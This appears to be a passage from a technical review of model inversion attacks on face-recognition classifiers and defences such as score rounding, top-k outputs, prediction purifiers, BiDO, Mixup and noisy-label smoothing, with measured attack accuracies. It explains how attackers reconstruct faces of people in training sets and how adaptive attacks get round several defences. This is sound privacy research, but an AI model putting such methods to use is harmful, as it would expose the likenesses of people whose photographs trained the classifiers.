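Han and colleagues' comparison uses images of 64 by 64 pixels and classifiers that cover at most 1,000 people. Li, Zhang and colleagues object that this makes the attacks unrealistically easy, especially when the public and private photographs come from the same collection. They attack classifiers that take images of up to 224 by 224 pixels and were trained on photographs of 2,622 to 10,575 people.

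*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) raises the related objection that some score-based and label-only attacks have outperformed white-box attacks, but only older ones designed for small images. The paper considers recent high-resolution white-box attacks "likely to outperform" score-based and label-only attacks, but it doesn't test this because it runs only white-box attacks. One of these, IF-GMI, reached 98.7% on an ordinary ResNet-152 covering the 530 people in FaceScrub.

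BREP-MI may work less well with high-resolution generators, because its estimated direction gets noisier as the latent vector gets longer. The typical cosine of 0.3 for 100 numbers falls to about 0.14 for the 512 numbers of a StyleGAN input, so each step makes less progress. Score-based searches also have more directions to explore in a larger latent space, so the gap may not widen. Nguyen and colleagues' test at 128 by 128 pixels didn't include a score-based attack, so it doesn't show whether the gap widens.

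## Whether hiding or altering the scores protects training images

An operator can make a classifier's output less informative without changing the classifier. The options, from mildest to strongest, are to round the scores, show only the highest few, alter the whole score vector, or return only the label. The table applies each option to the photograph of A from the five-person example.

| Output | A | B | C | D | E |
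|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.6931 | 0.2550 | 0.0345 | 0.0127 | 0.0047 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two highest scores | 0.6931 | 0.2550 | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Altered so that C, D and E are equal | 0.6931 | 0.2550 | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |
| Label | winner | | | | |

Every row still shows that A is the predicted class, so none of these measures can make the best attack weaker than the best label-only attack. For example, LOKT reached 93.9% attack accuracy from labels alone on the FaceNet64 classifier for CelebA. Hiding or altering the scores cannot bring accuracy below that if the attacker can make as many queries as LOKT did.

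Hiding the scores can still protect a single photograph of A, even when it can't protect A's likeness.

### Rounding

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding the confidence scores of their softmax regression model against the version of MI-Face that estimates gradients from scores. The attack produced no recognisable face with scores in steps of 0.05, and no image at all with steps of 0.1.

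The attack failed because rounding hides the effect of changing a single pixel. If the classifier scores all 40 people about equally on MI-Face's blank starting image, each score is about 1/40, or 0.025. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, that score is zero and stays zero when one pixel changes, so the search never moves beyond the starting image.

Later attacks don't depend on such small differences. MIRROR and RLB-MI compare whole faces, and even after rounding, a face that scores 0.60 for A ranks above one that scores 0.40. Rounding would slow RLB-MI at the beginning, when A's score might rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 and both values round to zero. But the attacker could use labels to find a first face, as BREP-MI does, and then switch to the rounded scores.

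Rounded scores can also carry much more information than a label. If they still add up to one, a vector in steps of 0.05 amounts to dividing 20 equal portions among 40 people. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{59}{20} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

which is about 51 bits, compared with 5.3 bits for a label. Real vectors carry less than this limit, especially when the classifier is confident. If A's score is above 0.975, it rounds to 1 and everyone else's rounds to 0, which leaves only the label.

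Rounding should protect single photographs better than it protects classes. When scores are rounded to steps of 0.05, any score below 0.025 becomes zero. Since the scores sum to 1, at most 40 can remain above zero, regardless of how many people the classifier covers. In the experiment by Yang, Chang and Liang, a side view was reconstructed as a frontal view when the attacker had only the 50 highest scores. Rounding would have removed the scores that restored the pose. It would affect honest users little, since few of them need to distinguish 0.69 from 0.70.

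### Showing only the highest scores

A service that shows ten scores out of 1,000 gives its users nearly everything they would look at, but it offers less protection than the number of hidden scores suggests. Yang, Chang and Liang's reconstructions from ten scores out of 530 were more generic but still recognisable.

The hidden scores matter even less to an attacker who wants a person's likeness. RLB-MI needs only A's score and the highest score among the other names, and the top-ten list includes both whenever A is on it. If every name were equally likely to come up, A would be on the list for 1% of random faces, compared with 0.1% when the service returns only the label. The attacker would find a usable starting face about ten times as fast and could then use A's exact score to guide the search.

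The longer list would help most with people whom the classifier rarely gives as the label. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier covering 8,631 people, and a list of ten names per face from it would presumably include many people who never came up as the label.

### Altering the vector

The simplest alteration is to add random noise to the scores. If the operator draws new noise for every query, an attacker can submit the same image 100 times and average the scores, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Averaging doesn't work on a leaked score vector, because the attacker doesn't have the photograph that produced it and can't submit it again.

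Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, instead trained a network to remove detail from the scores. Their purifier compresses the classifier's scores into fewer numbers, then produces a new score vector of the original length. For FaceScrub, it compresses 530 scores into 200 numbers. It learns from images outside the classifier's training set, so it keeps common patterns and loses details peculiar to one image.

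The researchers also trained the purifier against a practice attacker. If $F$ is the classifier, $G$ the purifier and $H$ an inversion model, the training solves

$$\min_G \max_H \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathcal{R}(G(F(x)), F(x)) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(G(F(x)), \text{label}) - \alpha\, \mathcal{R}(x, H(G(F(x)))) \,\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures the difference between two vectors or two images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and the second preserves the label. The last term rewards the purifier when the practice attacker, which continues to train, reconstructs the image badly.

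In the tests, attackers tried to reconstruct images from the model's scores. The table gives the average reconstruction error, so higher values are better for the operator. The rows use different scales.

| Data | Scores per image | No defence | Purifier alone | With practice attacker | Classifier's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 530 | 0.0114 | 0.0443 | 0.0448 | 77.68% → 77.48% |
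| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.4357 | 1.4785 | 1.4941 | 95.92% → 95.80% |

The error almost quadrupled on faces, and the purifier alone produced nearly all of that increase. The error rose by only 4% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ten scores already revealed little about the image.

The purified FaceScrub scores differed from the originals by about 3%. The figure is low because it mostly reflects the large scores, while much of the detail about a photograph is in the small ones. In the five-person example, giving C, D and E the same score changes the vector by about 2.2% by this measure but removes all information about which of the three A most resembles.

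Altering the scores protects training images only if it removes the information that inversion uses. The MemGuard defence adds noise chosen to defeat membership inference. With MemGuard, the reconstruction error on FaceScrub was 0.0116, nearly the same as without any defence.

The purifier does little to stop an attacker who uses only labels. In Yang, Shao and colleagues' membership inference tests on FaceScrub, a label-only attack was right 61.36% of the time without the purifier and 61.34% with it. They didn't test class reconstruction, but the purifier changes few labels, so BREP-MI and LOKT should work about as well with it as without it.

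*Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also alters the output of a trained classifier, to defend against attackers who can only query the model. It tries to minimise conditional mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the image to someone who already knows the image's class. The paper proves that minimising this quantity is a special case of the information bottleneck, a general method for keeping what an output needs for its task and discarding the rest.

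Conditional mutual information is a better measure of the risk that an attacker reconstructs a particular training image than of the risk that they reconstruct a likeness of a class. If a face classifier labels every photograph correctly and returns only the label, someone who already knows the class learns nothing more from the output, so the conditional mutual information is zero. BREP-MI and LOKT could still use those labels to search for a likeness of each person.

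### Returning only the label

Of these measures, returning only the label protects a single photograph best. Yang, Shao and colleagues used it as a baseline and found that it somewhat reduced image reconstruction, but they consider it impractical when users need to know how confident the classifier is.

Face recognition often has that need. A system that checks people against a watchlist must reject strangers, usually by ignoring matches below a threshold. If the system returns only labels, it gives every stranger a name and the user has no warning. The operator can apply the threshold itself and return "no match", but then the attacker learns that any face that passes scored above the threshold, and can run a search like BREP-MI's against that stricter boundary.

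Hiding the scores may do little more against class reconstruction than raise the number of queries an attacker needs. The extra queries make the attack more expensive and give the operator more chances to notice it.

### Limiting what the classifier learns

Other defences change the training so that the classifier has less to reveal. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) introduced MID, which penalises the information that a prediction contains about the input. BiDO (2022) applies a similar penalty inside the network. It reduces the statistical dependence between the images and the intermediate features while strengthening the dependence between those features and the labels.

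Nguyen and colleagues used LOKT, a label-only attack, on classifiers defended with BiDO or MID. Its accuracy was 60.73% against BiDO and 60.33% against MID, compared with 87% to 94% on undefended CelebA classifiers with matching public photographs. The defences may therefore have made the attack less accurate, but it still succeeded for most people.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* questions whether these defences work for the stated reason. For a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, BiDO's own measure of dependence at the four layers tested was 71.7 to 72.7 without the defence and slightly higher, 73.6 to 73.7, with it. Changing the weight of BiDO's penalty brought the measure below 10 at three of the layers, but attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

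These attacks were white-box, as in most tests of defences applied during training. An attack that uses gradients can fail because the defence makes the gradients less useful, even though the classifier still contains information about the training images. Such a failure is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Overconfidence about strangers

*Confidently Wrong* describes one way in which defences mislead an attack. It examines BiDO and two other methods:

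- MIDRE erases random parts of the training images.
- Negative label smoothing trains the classifier towards a target slightly above 1 for the correct person and slightly below 0 for everyone else. No score can reach these targets, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart.

The researchers gave each classifier photographs of people it had no class for and averaged its highest score for each photograph. The average was 0.42 for an ordinary classifier, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. They also trained eight versions of each defence at different strengths. The versions that gave strangers higher scores were harder to attack, with correlations of −0.91 to −0.96 between those scores and attack success.

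This affects an attack on A because the attack starts from generated faces, which the classifier was not trained on. With an ordinary classifier, A's score rises gradually as the face comes to resemble A, but with these defended classifiers it approaches 1 while the face still looks like someone else. The gradient then shrinks and the search stalls.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the classifiers' confidence without retraining them. They divided all the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

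$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the five-person example, A's score is 0.69 at $T = 1$, 0.34 at $T = 4$ and 0.98 at $T = 0.25$. A has the highest score each time, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order.

For defended classifiers, raising the temperature from 4 to 35 lowered the average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37. Attack accuracy rose from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. For an ordinary classifier, the opposite change raised confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

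The experiment supports a link between confidence and attack accuracy, but the stalled search may not be the main cause. The attack, PPA, computes its gradients from normalised logits. If normalising means dividing the logits by their overall size, the temperature cancels out and can't affect the search. The temperature could still affect how PPA chooses starting faces and final images, because it uses confidence scores to choose them. If nearly every candidate scores close to 1, the scores make it hard to tell which face is best.

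An attacker with the complete scores can undo a change of temperature by converting the scores back to logits, dividing the logits by any number and applying softmax again. Rounding would prevent this by turning the small scores into zeros, so rounding could be more useful with a temperature change than alone.

### What this means for a label-only attacker

Changing the temperature doesn't change any label, so BREP-MI and LOKT would get exactly the same answers at $T = 4$ and at $T = 35$, although PPA's accuracy nearly tripled between the two. Any protection from inflated confidence alone therefore can't stop an attacker who sees only labels. Inflated confidence could even make a score-based attack do worse than a label-only one, if the score-based attack doesn't correct for the misleading scores.

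The defences could still hinder label-only attacks, because training a classifier differently also moves its decision boundaries, which changes the labels it gives some generated faces. *Confidently Wrong* doesn't separate these effects for labels, since it runs only white-box attacks. LOKT's 60.73% against BiDO shows that label-only attacks can remain quite effective against at least one of the three defences.

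The overconfidence also harms honest users, because a confidence threshold then barely keeps strangers out. Suppose the operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of the photographs of people on the classifier's list. An ordinary classifier then also accepts 19% of strangers' photographs, while one trained with negative label smoothing accepts 98%.

### Mixing training photographs

*Confidently Wrong* proposes Input Mixup as an alternative. This existing training technique blends pairs of photographs and their labels. A blend of 70% A and 30% B gets the target scores 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B:

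$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

Mixup reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. The classifier's test accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%, and its confidence on people outside its training set fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Mixup gave the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of two datasets, two network designs and two white-box attacks.

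Blending the labels alone isn't enough. Ordinary label smoothing also softens the training targets but leaves the photographs unblended, and PPA's accuracy against it was 86.3%. Mixup seems to work by changing how the classifier responds to images that fall between two people's faces. This could change the labels the classifier outputs as well as its scores, so Mixup might also hinder BREP-MI or LOKT, but the study doesn't test those attacks.

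### Attacks adjusted to the defence

A month before *Confidently Wrong* appeared, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* showed that low attack accuracy can result from a badly tuned attack. The researchers used PPA's generator against the same defended classifiers, but with a learning rate ten times higher and a different loss function.

One replacement borrows negative label smoothing from the defence. With $C$ people and $\alpha = -0.05$, the attack's target for A is

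$$q_A = (1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

For 530 people this is about 1.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to A's logit is $p_A - q_A$. As A's score approaches 1, this gradient approaches 0 with the ordinary target of 1 but −0.05 with a target of 1.05, so the attack still has a direction to follow.

The table gives attack accuracy on ResNet-152 classifiers, first for standard PPA and then for the best of the standard and adjusted versions.

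| Training method | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% → 90.6% | 25.6% → 66.8% |

On FaceScrub, the adjusted attack was more accurate against Mixup than the standard attack was against an ordinary classifier, which weakens the case for Mixup. However, standard PPA reached 48.8% accuracy against this Mixup classifier and only 10.9% against the one in *Confidently Wrong*, so the two teams must have trained theirs differently. These results don't show how well the adjusted attack would work against the more resistant classifier.

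An attacker who sees the scores could use the new loss to rank faces in a gradient-free search, because the loss depends only on the score vector. The loss keeps improving as the other people's scores shrink, even when A's score is already close to 1. Rounding or hiding the small scores would remove that signal. A label-only attacker can't compute the loss.

A defence can also look strong or weak depending on which classifier is used to evaluate the attack. The researchers re-evaluated the same reconstructions from standard PPA with a second, adversarially trained classifier. Attack accuracy rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target model, but fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the ordinary FaceScrub classifier in the table.

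### Privacy at the expense of robustness

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports tests of MID, BiDO and a third defence, TL-DMI, to support its claim about non-robust features, which tiny changes to an image can disrupt. TL-DMI trains most of the network on public data and uses the private photographs to adjust only part of it.

The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on images that an adversary had slightly altered. In one test, each pixel could change by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eighth of a grey level in an ordinary image file. An ordinary FaceScrub ResNet-152 identified 89.9% of the altered images correctly. The TL-DMI version identified none of them, although it was right on 91.1% of unaltered images. The PPA attack's accuracy was 88.2% against the ordinary classifier and 19.0% against the TL-DMI version. Across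 these defences, classifier accuracy on unaltered and altered images together explained about 95% of the variation in attack accuracy.

The researchers deliberately made a classifier fragile to test whether fragility causes the protection. Their method, AT-AT, makes a tiny change to a photograph of A so that the classifier answers B, then trains the classifier to label the altered image B. It also trains on unaltered photographs as usual. The classifier learns to rely on patterns that people can't see. With this training, PPA's accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%.

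AT-AT was also the method least affected by the adjusted attacks in the October paper. Attack accuracy stayed at 5.8% on FaceScrub and rose only from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* treats AT-AT as a research tool and doesn't recommend using it in practice, because anyone who can alter an image slightly can control the model's output.

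The same paper extends the link between robustness and leakage to more defences and to adversarial training. A formula fitted to the earlier defences explained 74% of the variation across the newer ones with the adjusted attacks and the adversarially trained evaluation classifier, compared with 60% in the standard test. Mejia and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps attackers may therefore apply to newer attacks after all.

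These results come from white-box attacks, but a classifier's reliance on invisible patterns could also matter to a label-only attacker because, unlike a change of temperature, it affects the labels. A generator may not reproduce the patterns that the classifier uses to recognise A. The labels that the classifier gives to generated faces would then reveal little about A's appearance, so BREP-MI would follow unhelpful boundaries and LOKT would train its surrogates on unhelpful labels.

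### Keeping the label constant around each image

*Robust Privacy* is unusual in testing a defence against a label-only attack. For each query, the service makes $N$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each and returns the label that most copies get. Because small changes to the image rarely alter the majority, the label stays constant in a small neighbourhood around it. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the radius of that neighbourhood is at least

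$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies labelled A, $p_B$ is an upper limit on the share for any other person, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Someone who sees only the label can't tell the submitted image from any other image within that radius, apart from a small chance that the estimate is wrong.

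The researchers ran BREP-MI on 100 people whom a CelebA classifier was trained to recognise, and compared the defence with randomised response and differentially private training (DP-SGD). Randomised response sometimes replaces the label with a random name. DP-SGD limits the influence of each training photograph and adds noise during training.

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
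|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 44% | 100% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 21% | 98.4% |
| Robust Privacy, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 17% | 95.0% |
| Randomised response | 71% | 95.4% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 44% | 97.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 17% | 61.7% |

These results use 100 copies per query, so the operator does 100 times as much computation. With $\sigma = 0.1$, attack accuracy fell to 4%. The classifier's accuracy is probably lower in practice than the last column shows. The undefended classifier identified all 1,000 test images correctly, whereas similar CelebA classifiers identify about 90% of new photographs, so the test images may have come from the training set. The DP-SGD classifiers were trained with too little noise for the method's formal privacy guarantee to be meaningful.

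The neighbourhood in which the label is guaranteed to stay constant is too small to support the paper's explanation that a constant label hides the direction of the boundary from BREP-MI. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the guaranteed radius is only about $1.7\sigma$ at the paper's 99% confidence level, or 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.1$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread over a face's 12,288 values averages 0.0015 per value, less than half a grey level. BREP-MI's test points are visibly different faces, which lie far outside this neighbourhood.

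The fall in attack accuracy must therefore have another cause. The noise may change which names the classifier gives to generated faces, so that the attack finds a usable starting face for fewer people or its search moves towards poorer likenesses. An attacker who knows about the defence might be able to compensate, for example by choosing different radii, but the experiment used BREP-MI's recommended settings.

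LOKT would be a harder test of the defence because it attacks a copy of the classifier, where the operator can't add noise to the answers. *Robust Privacy* reports that the defence isn't designed to stop an attacker from making such a copy through many queries. In a test on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy fell mainly as the protected classifier's accuracy fell.
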